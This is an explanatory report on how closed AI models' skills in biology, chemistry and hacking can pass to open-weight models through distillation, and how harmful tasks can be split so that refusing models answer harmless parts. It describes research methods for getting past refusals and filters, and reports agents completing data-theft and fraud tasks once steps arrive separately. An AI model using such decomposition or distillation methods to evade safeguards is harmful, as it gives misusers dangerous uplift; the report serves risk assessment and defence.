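# Distilling closed AI models into open ones to add biological or cyber skill

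## Closed teachers, open students and the worry about dangerous skills

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program predicts text well. Some companies keep a model's weights private and let others use the model only as a service, through a chat window or an API, the interface through which programs send requests and receive answers. Such models, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are called closed. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further. Many people call these models "open source", but the training data and code usually stay private, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

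Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to improve small, cheap models, usually without objection. The worry arises when the teacher is closed, the student is open, and the teacher has biology or computer security skills that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The teacher's developer can block such uses. If the student learns the same skills from the teacher's answers, perhaps even from answers that look harmless, those skills will be in a model whose use nobody controls.

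### Why safeguards hold on one side only

Makers of closed models combine several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, usually smaller models, screen inputs and outputs. Account checks and monitoring help the company find and ban people who misuse the service. All of these except refusal training sit outside the weights, on machines that users can't alter. The company can also withdraw a model version after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. People do find prompts that get past a closed model's refusals, but the company can see the traffic and respond.

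Publishing the weights removes most of these protections. A developer can ship a filter alongside an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can leave it out. Refusal training stays in the weights, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat the safeguards of any model, and that tamper-resistant methods can only make this more laborious. Thousands of variants without safeguards are already in circulation. Developers also cannot recall weights once they are published. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI cannot retrieve those copies.

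In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two leading open-weight models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one of them occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals without much effort. AISI also lists real benefits of openness, including private hosting and safety research that needs the weights, though these come from the same open access that creates the risk. Because refusals can be bypassed, an open-weight model's capabilities matter more than what it will refuse, and distillation is one way to change those capabilities.

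### Matching probabilities and training on text

Distillation in its classic form needs more than the teacher's answers. A neural network that has to choose among options (which digit an image shows, which word comes next) computes a score $z_i$ for each option $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become easier to see. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the whole list of a large network's probabilities, which they called soft targets. For a language model, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is then

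$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_j \sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log p_{\text{student}}(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$, and $k$ runs over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary.

The probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are useful because they show how it generalises. It may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. A student trained on these probabilities learns something about the shapes of all three digits. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the soft targets.

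In another test directly relevant to harmless-looking training data, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the examples on which the student learned from the teacher. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher produced for examples of other digits.

An outsider who uses a closed model through an API rarely gets these probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, treats text-only access as the normal condition for anyone distilling GPT-5 or Claude. Of the two classic objectives, that leaves supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model to reproduce example answers. The outsider collects an answer $y$ that the teacher has generated for prompt $x$ and minimises

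$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_j \log p_{\text{student}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The inner sum over the vocabulary is gone, so at each position the student learns which token the teacher produced but not which other tokens were likely.

Training on the teacher's sampled answers instead of its probabilities loses nothing in the limit of infinitely many samples. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, point out that the text loss, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher, equals the loss for matching the teacher's full distribution over whole answers. But the student may need a very large number of answers. An option with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples, whereas a list of probabilities shows it at once. The experiment with the missing 3s would also fail if the student saw only the labels of the other nine digits, without the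 teacher's probabilities.

A student model can still learn well from text. Kim and Rush trained machine translation students on a single output per sentence. For one language pair, the teacher assigned that output an average probability of only 1.3%. Their best student still ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. A page of explanation from a modern model, with steps and reasons, also contains far more information than a digit's label.

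Text has its own drawback because it mixes the teacher's decisions with its writing style. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of models that operate web pages, describes small students that use part of their training to learn a large teacher's phrasing and tone when they only need to learn which button to press.

### With permission and without

The usual distinction between legitimate and illegitimate distillation comes from *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Distillation is authorised when a company distils its own model, or when the teacher is open and its licence allows the practice. The developer may then have access to the teacher's probabilities and even its internal activations. Unauthorised distillation, which the Forum calls adversarial, often relies on covert or indirect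 access, provides only the teacher's outputs, and in many cases breaks the provider's terms of use. The student's quality then depends partly on how many outputs the outsider can collect and how much computing power is available for training. The Forum lists scientific reasoning among the likely targets because it bears on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also lists the ability to write and run code over long tasks, which can be used in cyberattacks.

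The American government makes much the same distinction. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, praised distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models and condemned covert copying on an industrial scale. American companies and agencies accused several Chinese developers of such copying during 2026.

Whether distillation is permitted, however, is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. An open teacher with a generous licence could lawfully pass on a dangerous skill, while a firm that copies Claude's manner for a customer-service bot breaks the terms without giving anyone such a skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) links illicit distillation to danger by warning that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. That is plausible,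 but the announcement includes no measurements to support it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest. The best-known early experiment on copying ChatGPT suggests the opposite on this one issue.

### The early doubt: style or ability

In the spring of 2023, more and more people in the field thought that distillation would soon erase the lead of closed models. Small open models trained on the answers of OpenAI's systems seemed nearly as good as the originals, and the developers of one of them, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of it came from conversations that users had posted on the web, which the team could collect without querying OpenAI's API.

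The copies impressed human raters but did poorly on tests with right and wrong answers. Some 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and they rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before any imitation and 15 after training on the broad mix of conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data did not help on coding or general knowledge either.

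The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. Almost all of the copies' answers had an authoritative tone, which crowd workers without expertise mistook for substance. Asking non-experts whether an answer seems good may therefore be a misleading way to measure dangerous skill.

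The copies also imitated ChatGPT's caution. The more ChatGPT text they trained on, the less toxic their outputs became, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. So a student can learn its teacher's refusals, contrary to what one might expect from Anthropic's warning. This is little reassurance when the student's weights are open, because later training can remove the refusals.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single narrow task, and this result matters more for dangerous skills than the paper's title does. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-weight model's score on Natural Questions rose from 20 to 27. That closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT, or about 64%, a share known as the performance gap recovered (PGR). Someone with a harmful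 purpose doesn't need a model that matches ChatGPT at everything and may need only one skill. Still, short trivia questions are very different from laboratory work or network intrusion, and it is hard to say from this experiment alone how far the result extends.

They explained the broad failure by arguing that a model acquires most of its knowledge in its first, very large round of training, and that fine-tuning mainly draws out what is already there. On this view, imitation should work better as open base models improve, and they have improved greatly since 2023. Teachers' outputs have changed too. Many researchers now fine-tune students on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, although providers of closed models usually hide the full trace.

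Outsiders have also found better ways to use a teacher's plain text. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on that text raised a small open model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by only 2.5 percentage points. The score rose 39 points when the researchers instead used the text to build grading criteria and trained the model on its own graded attempts.

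Distilled students may still be partly mimicking their teachers. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how much reasoning a model does on a problem with how long people take over it. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 0.53 for the students' base models, but only 0.34 for the students after distillation. They had learned to write out long reasoning without learning when a problem needs it. They can still get answers right, so the finding is more relevant to how they work than to whether they are dangerous.

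### Three actors and two questions

How worrying this is depends on who does the distilling. A lone novice with a home computer, an ordinary account and no experience of training models will probably not distil a model but use whatever others have published. Novices are also the users least able to tell sound technical advice from a confident imitation, so a student model that has copied only style offers them little uplift (how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than without it).

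A skilled small team can collect thousands of answers, check them and train on them. A single server with eight graphics processors was enough for some of the 2023 imitation models. The largest open-weight models, however, take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues argue that this concentrates the risk at the frontier among well-resourced actors. This seems right about who can make a dangerous version, but it is less reassuring about who can use one because, as they also note, a single modified copy can spread to many people.

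A company or a state can work on a much larger scale. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. Such a company presumably wants a competitive product, not a weapon, and any dangerous skill would come with general improvement in science and coding. But if it then publishes the weights, it has done the expensive part of the work for the small team and, indirectly, for the novice.

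For each of these actors, we need to know whether the skill transfers at all, judged by what the student can do rather than how it sounds. We also need to know whether the closed teacher was necessary, or whether textbooks, an open-weight teacher or additional ordinary training would have worked as well. Experiments often show that a skill transfers without showing that the teacher was necessary. In the 2015 digit experiment, for instance, the small network that made 146 errors was trained without the techniques used to prevent overfitting in the large one, so some of the improvement from distillation might have been possible without any teacher.

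The 2026 mathematics study allows a more direct comparison because it used the same small student and the same grading method with two teachers. The student's score on one problem set rose from 24% to 65% with text from the closed GPT-5.2, and to 63% with text from an open-weight model of 30 billion weights. On three other sets, the closed teacher's advantage was between about 3 and 6 points. The skill clearly transferred, and most of it did not require a closed teacher. However, competition mathematics has easily checked answers and strong open teachers, and the biological and cyber skills that cause the most concern may have neither.

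## Splitting a harmful task between a strong safe model and a weak open one

Without any training, someone can use a closed model to extend what an open-weight model can do, by sending the closed model the parts of a task it will answer and leaving the rest to the open one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this on tasks that the closed model refused and the open one mostly could not do.

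### Hard harmless parts and easy harmful ones

The idea assumes that many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is harmful. For example, writing a good program for a website takes skill but hurts nobody, while adding a security hole to it takes less skill. A closed model with good refusal training won't add the hole. A weak open-weight model will, but it often can't write the program.

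In the formal set-up, an adversary has several models and a yes-or-no criterion for the output they want. At each turn, the adversary picks a model and a prompt, then reads the answer before choosing the next. This only helps people who want to automate the work or who couldn't produce the output themselves.

Jones and colleagues split tasks in two ways. In manual splitting, a person decides once how to divide a family of tasks. They did this for programs with a deliberate vulnerability (300 cases) and for sexually explicit images (300 prompts). In automatic splitting, the weak model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task with those solutions in its prompt. They used this for 130 hacking scripts and for tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. The strong models were OpenAI's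 image generator DALL-E 3 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3. The weak ones were open-weight models from 2022 and 2023.

Splitting a task might help even without a second model, so each weak model also did both halves alone. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the pairs. The strong model is DALL-E 3 for images and Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the three, for the other tasks.

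| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Weak model doing both halves | Strong model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs | Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Vulnerable programs | Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Vulnerable programs | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

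The Llama 2 70B row most clearly supports the claim in the paper's title, because both models nearly always failed alone. Mistral 7B already succeeded alone in about a quarter of cases, so it is hard to call it safe for this task, and pairing it with a strong model made an existing problem worse. Some pairs gained almost nothing. Llama 2 13B succeeded in only 4% of cases even with Claude 3 Opus, presumably because it could not manage the small harmful edit. The premise therefore has to hold for the particular weak model as well as for the task.

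The measurements have weaknesses. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking tasks and GPT-4 graded the results, and even some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without a model's help. In the tweet experiment, GPT-4 also simulated the users. A rise from 3% to 43% is too large to blame on an unreliable grader, but the rise from 11% to 22% on hacking scripts, with standard errors of about 3 points on each figure, is less certain. None of the tasks involved biology.

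### What a set of answers gives away

Counting completed tasks is too coarse a measure for dangerous knowledge, because an answer can bring someone closer to the knowledge without containing it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, so a filter that reliably blocks the text solves the problem. An inferential adversary wants to learn something and can infer it from a series of answers that are each acceptable, so safety depends on what someone can infer from the whole series.

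Their measure takes a question whose correct answer the provider wants to keep from people. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer at the start, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability after reading the model's replies to other questions. Then

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence has grown, and the factor in front reduces the score if the adversary still doesn't know the answer. A rise from 10% to 90% and one from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores a hundred times as high.

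Glukhov and colleagues tested this by having small open-weight models question a larger model behind a safety filter. They took target questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that stands in for dangerous knowledge, and kept only those the filter flagged as unsafe. When Mistral 7B asked harmless subquestions, average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 when it used a standard automated jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The subquestions also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attempt against 1.15. In chemistry, the difference for Mistral 7B (0.48 against 0.32) could easily be chance. Because the test is multiple choice, these figures measure knowledge and not the ability to do laboratory work.

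A provider that wants a guarantee against inferential adversaries has to cap leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that this makes the model less useful to other users. Their simplest mechanism returns the model's real answer some of the time and a blank otherwise. If the most revealing question would leak five times the permitted amount, the provider can give a real answer only one time in five, and an innocent user gets a fifth of the usefulness. Leakage also adds up over questions. To keep ten independent answers within the same total, the provider has to cut the limit for each to a tenth, so it can give a real answer only one time in fifty.

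Nobody would run a commercial service that way, and a provider couldn't easily calculate the worst case, which depends on what the adversary already believes. But a second theorem limits how much an innocent user can learn from any mechanism that gives this guarantee, and the limit is tightest when the user's question is close to the adversary's. The restriction therefore falls mainly on people such as vaccine researchers, who need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. It is an open question how much realistic safeguards, which don't offer a worst-case guarantee, would restrict them.

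OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the same overlap, noting that most high-risk biology queries could serve either research or harm. It measures progress in the usual way, by grading each answer separately. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of those from a version of GPT-5 were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from the older model o3. This is a real improvement, but grading answers separately doesn't show whether several mildly harmful ones add up to a seriously harmful one.

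### From two safe models to an unsafe pair

Models that are each safe alone can be unsafe in combination, so developers cannot establish that a combination is safe by testing each model separately. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal example in which one agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden result requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security engineers have studied such combinations for decades. If a combination is safe, however, its parts are too, because the combination can do whatever they can. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes this point about the add-on skills of AI agents.

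This shows that unsafe pairs are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are. In 42.6% of the 900 records of AI tool use that Spera examined, some step needed several capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure is a poor guide to dangerous ones.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it fails to accomplish the task on its own, which is roughly what developers test. They reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output, because a simple spell-checker would then count as unsafe. They conclude that it is more useful to treat safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends on the context of use, which an adversary can hide from the model. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety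 is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures do belong in the model. The experiments partly support O'Keefe, because Claude 3 Opus's refusals forced the adversary to leave the harmful half to a weaker model, and when that model was Llama 2 13B, the attempt nearly always failed.

Whether a closed model is unsafe depends on how much uplift it gives. Contributing something to a harmful result isn't enough to make it unsafe, since a compiler can do that too.

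### Later tests with stronger models

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured this uplift with newer models. They criticise the earlier work because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues give, so an adversary could ask those models directly. Their own test has 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained Claude models refused and small open-weight models usually got wrong.

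When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-5 the questions directly, it refused nearly all of them and scored 1.3%. When the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B split the questions into subquestions for GPT-5 and combined its replies, the score was 45%. Training the small model to split questions better raised the score to 51%. Comparing these scores with 1.3% exaggerates the gain, because a model that refuses scores lower than one that guesses. In a control without any strong model, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5 contributed roughly 12 to 23 points. GPT-5 also answered only about half of the subquestions, which suggests that some of the hard parts of these biology questions still triggered its refusals.

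The closed model adds less when the open model is stronger. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, although help from Google's Gemini 2.5 added 12 points (with a standard error of 6). Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, but it had refused some of the questions when asked directly, and an adversary could remove those refusals without a closed model.

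The test also can't measure knowledge that only closed models have. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three strong models agreed, and two of the three models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, have open weights, so strong open models could already answer these questions. In cybersecurity, where there were just 15 questions, the gains were smaller, partly because the closed models refused less when asked directly.

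Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven newer agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 253 tasks such as data theft and financial fraud inside a simulated company. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole, and completed at most 2.8%. When the same tasks arrived as separate steps, each without a record of the others, these agents refused 6% to 17% and completed 43% to 68%. A single agent carried out all the steps, so the experiment tested splitting tasks without pairing two models. It shows that the weakness has persisted through several generations of refusal training, and that an agent can complete some harmful tasks without a weak partner. A small Llama model without refusals attempted all the tasks and completed none, so removing refusals was not enough by itself.

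### Search engines and textbooks

Libraries and search engines also answer harmless subquestions, and few people would call them unsafe for it. *Forbidden Science* (2025) argues that search is riskier than a language model, because search leads straight to detailed technical sources, while a model tends to generalise, leave out crucial details and introduce errors. The usual reply, stated clearly in *No More, No Less* (2026), is that although the information exists elsewhere, the long education needed to use it protected the public, and a model can explain the material step by step to anyone.

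The objection is strongest for plain facts. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open-weight models without refusals were enough to solve most existing misuse tests. The objection is much weaker for custom work. In the vulnerable-code experiment, the strong model wrote a program to a particular specification, which can't be found in a textbook, and models now leave out fewer details than they did in early 2025. These experiments lack a baseline in which the weak model has a search engine. Without one, we can't say how much of the leakage in biology, or of GPT-5's 12 to 23 points, an adversary could have gotten from the web.

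### Borrowing a skill and keeping it

An adversary who pairs a closed model with a weak open one needs the closed model for every new task, so its provider can still look for patterns across many requests and cut the adversary off. But the weak model runs on the adversary's own machine, so, as Jones and colleagues point out, the defender sees only the harmless part of the work. With distillation, the adversary needs the closed model only while training the student model. Afterwards the student works alone and offline, and closing the account that collected the answers doesn't remove its skill.

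Splitting a task requires no training run, and it lets an adversary benefit immediately from each better closed model, whereas a distilled model keeps only what it learned in training. Splitting is therefore more practical than distillation for a novice with an ordinary account, although the novice still has to judge whether the assembled result is correct.

Automatic splitting resembles distillation in that the weak model does better at a harmful task after seeing a strong model's solutions to related harmless ones. In the experiments, the improvement lasted only while those solutions were in the prompt. Fine-tuning an open model on such solutions could make the improvement permanent, if they contain enough of the needed skill.

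## Training an open model on a closed model's harmless answers

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless answers contain enough to pass on a harmful skill. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then measured how well the open models could write instructions for making and handling chemical weapons. The largest gain closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and the closed one. The paper, presented at the large machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is the most direct published test of this kind of transfer. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which also made most of the closed models involved. One of them, Erik Jones, led the earlier work on splitting tasks between two models.

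### Harmless lessons and a harmful exam

As with splitting a task between the two models, this method relies on the closed model being more capable and the open model answering harmful requests that the closed one refuses. Training the open model on the closed model's harmless answers might make it more capable while it still answers those requests.

The team wrote questions in a harmless field close to the target, collected answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fine-tuned the open models on the pairs. They also removed any material that a copy of Claude judged useful for weapons. A real adversary would have no reason to filter the data this way, but doing so makes the result easier to interpret. Any skill the open models gained came from harmless text, so a provider could not have prevented it by getting better at detecting harmful requests.

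The four students were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from versions that other people had already modified not to refuse. The students were therefore as willing to answer before the training as after it, so a higher score reflects better answers rather than fewer refusals.

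The exam had eight tasks, each asking for detailed instructions on some part of producing or processing a chemical weapon. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used the same tasks to test classifiers meant to block this kind of help. The field is hard for a model because one small mistake can ruin a whole procedure.

Longer answers tend to get higher marks because they include more detail and are more likely to mention the right thing. A student model that had only learned to write longer answers would therefore appear to know more chemistry. To guard against this, in all but one experiment the team steered all the models towards answers of similar length and discarded any that were much too long or too short.

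### The performance gap recovered

The study reports its results as PGR. If $m$ is the score on a task, $W$ the weak model before training, $F$ the same model after fine-tuning, and $S$ the strong model, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

As an invented example, suppose the weak model scores 1.0, the strong model 3.0 and the trained student 1.8. The student has gained 0.8 of a possible 2.0 points, so its PGR is 40%. PGR is zero if training leaves the student's score unchanged, negative if training lowers it, and above 100% if the student beats the strong model.

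Kaunismaa and colleagues calculate PGR separately for each of the eight tasks and report the average, so every task counts equally, even if the two models' scores on it were almost the same before training. In a second invented task, the weak model gets 2.8 and both the strong model and the trained student get 3.0. PGR on that task is 100%, and the average over the two tasks is 70%, although the student has gained only 1.0 of the 2.2 points available across both tasks, or 45%. With eight tasks, one unusual result can change the average considerably.

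*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced PGR in OpenAI's research on the opposite situation, where a strong model learns from a weak one's labels. The upper limit in the formula was the strong model itself after training on correct labels, so PGR measured how much of the model's own ability it had shown. In the chemistry study, the upper limit is a different model, Claude, so PGR compares the student with Claude and doesn't measure whether either one writes instructions that would work.

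### Grading answers that nobody will try out

The researchers could not check instructions for a chemical weapon by carrying them out, so they graded them with two other methods. The simpler one, taken from the earlier Anthropic work, is a keyword rubric. A version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests wrote many good answers to each task, and the researchers listed the technical terms and values that appeared repeatedly. An answer's score is the share of these that it contains, so it can get full marks even if its steps are in an impossible order.

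The second method, which Kaunismaa and colleagues designed for this study, uses another AI model as a judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its refusals bypassed, compares the answer with reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. It compares them on three or four subgoals of each task, looking at technical accuracy, detail and whether the steps fit together. The final score runs from 0 to 8, and a 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references may contain errors, since they are only meant to give every model the same point of comparison.

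The team then checked both methods in three ways. First, they showed human experts on chemical weapons 120 pairs of answers, covering four of the eight tasks, and asked which answer in each pair would help an adversary more. The AI judge agreed with the experts on 88% of pairs, the keyword rubric on 75%, and simply choosing the longer answer on 72%. The judge is clearly more accurate than the other two, but it isn't clear that the rubric is more accurate than length, since a 3-point difference could easily be chance in a sample this small. However, the pairs came from models of quite different ability, and answers of similar quality would presumably be harder to rank.

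The second check used GPT-4.1 to plant realistic but serious mistakes in good answers. The AI judge lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes, and the rubric for 10.5%. This is a large improvement, but about half of the mistakes still didn't lower the score, in a field where one mistake can make the whole procedure fail. If Claude and the students made such mistakes equally often, PGR might still be about right. But a student that has learned Claude's style and only some of its chemistry probably makes more of them, in which case the true PGR is lower than the reported one.

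The last check used published procedures for harmless chemistry that experts had already vetted, which a good grading method should rank highly. The AI judge gave them 4.6 on average, compared with 2.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 0.8 for Llama's. But the vetted procedures contained only about 40% of the rubric's keywords, roughly the same as Llama's answers, while Claude's contained 82%. The rubric seems to reward writing what a Claude model would write. A student trained on Claude's answers would therefore score higher on the rubric even if its chemistry stayed the same, so the AI judge's scores are the ones to rely on.

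These scores also suggest how far Claude was from the expert standard. On the harmless tasks, a student that closed 40% of the gap between Llama and Claude would rise from 0.8 to about 1.5, still far below 4.6. The weapons tasks had no vetted answers to compare with, so we don't know whether the distance there is similar.

### What the students gained

According to the AI judge, all four students improved substantially. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest PGR, 38.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 24.7%. Llama 3.3 70B's PGR was higher on the keyword rubric, 61.5%, as expected, because the rubric rewards Claude's vocabulary. Gemma 2 27B had the lowest PGR on the rubric, 34.2%, so the results don't show that larger students always learn more.

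To test whether the closed teacher was necessary, the team repeated the training with roughly similar amounts of text from two other sources. In one comparison, the open model wrote both the questions and the answers, so any gain would come from the training procedure and not from Claude. In the other, the team trained the open model on open chemistry textbooks, from high school to undergraduate level. Both alternatives produced small gains or made the model worse, and only training on Claude's answers improved all four open models on both measures.

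The comparison with the model's own answers is convincing because it used the same steps and the same kind of text, but the text came from a weaker model. The textbook comparison is weaker because both the source and the format changed. The student models were trained on the textbooks as continuous prose, whereas Claude's material consisted of questions and answers, much like the exam. *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large study of how well fine-tuning adds knowledge to a model, raises the possibility that earlier failures were partly due to training on encyclopedia-style articles, and its results vary drastically with the kind of training data. The textbooks may therefore have failed because of their format rather than because they lacked the chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues also briefly tested textbook material rewritten as questions and answers, but they report this in an appendix and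 base their conclusion on the plain version. Introductory textbooks are also only one kind of public source.

A more serious gap is that the main experiments do not include a strong open-weight teacher. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, was good enough to write reference answers for the judge. In the mathematics study described earlier, an open-weight teacher was nearly as useful as GPT-5.2. If the same were true in chemistry, blocking access to Claude would achieve little. The experiments show that these students needed a teacher better than themselves, but not whether that teacher had to be a closed model.

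### Better teachers and more examples

The team then kept the student and the harmless subject matter fixed and varied the teacher across successive Anthropic and OpenAI models. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher with each new release in either family. Claude 4 Opus, the best teacher they report on, brought PGR to 71.1%. Kaunismaa and colleagues pointed out in their conference talk that an adversary would not need a new idea to benefit from this, since the closed models improve anyway.

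The 71.1% measures the student against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not against Claude 4 Opus, its actual teacher. Suppose again that the weak model scores 1.0 and the older strong model 3.0, and that a student with a new teacher reaches 2.4. Its PGR is 70% by the old standard. If the new teacher would itself score 5.0, the student has closed only 1.4 of the 4.0 points between the weak model and its teacher, or 35%. The old standard is the right one for tracking whether students are getting more dangerous, because danger depends on what a student can do, not on how far ahead its teacher is. But the 71.1% doesn't show that open models are catching up with the best closed ones.

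The results behind the average also vary widely. On one task the student did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a PGR of about 180%. The other seven tasks must then average about 56%, still considerably more than the 38.8% with the older teacher.

More training data also helped, but more on some tasks than others. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on sets of different sizes, up to 10,000 examples. On some tasks it stopped improving after about 500 examples, but on three of the eight it was still improving at 10,000. In the talk, they said about 1,000 examples were enough for a significant gain. These numbers are small enough that a provider looking for unusually heavy use might not notice.

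### How close the harmless material has to be

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether the students had learned mainly style, as Gudibande and colleagues' broad imitation models did. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on Claude's answers in several fields and gave it the same chemical weapons exam each time. Claude's answers have much the same length and layout across technical subjects, so if the students had learned mainly style, answers on any of these subjects should have worked about as well as answers on chemistry. The table gives the average PGR with its standard error, based on the AI judge's grading.

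| Field of the harmless training material | PGR (%) |
|---|---|
| Closest to the target: same branch of chemistry, same kind of question | 33.7 ± 3.6 |
| Same branch of chemistry, other kinds of question | 28.6 ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9 ± 4.1 |
| Another branch of chemistry | 11.2 ± 3.5 |
| Another branch of chemistry, same kind of question | 7.4 ± 3.4 |

The figure in the top row is slightly lower than the 38.8% in the main experiment because the team produced this training material differently, to make all the fields comparable.

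The difference between the closest field and the other branch of chemistry is much too large to be chance. Smaller differences, such as those between the first two rows or between biology and the other branch of chemistry, could be chance. The results suggest that subject matter counted more than the form of the questions. Material from the right branch of chemistry did well even with the wrong kind of question, and the worst result came from using the right kind of question in the other branch.

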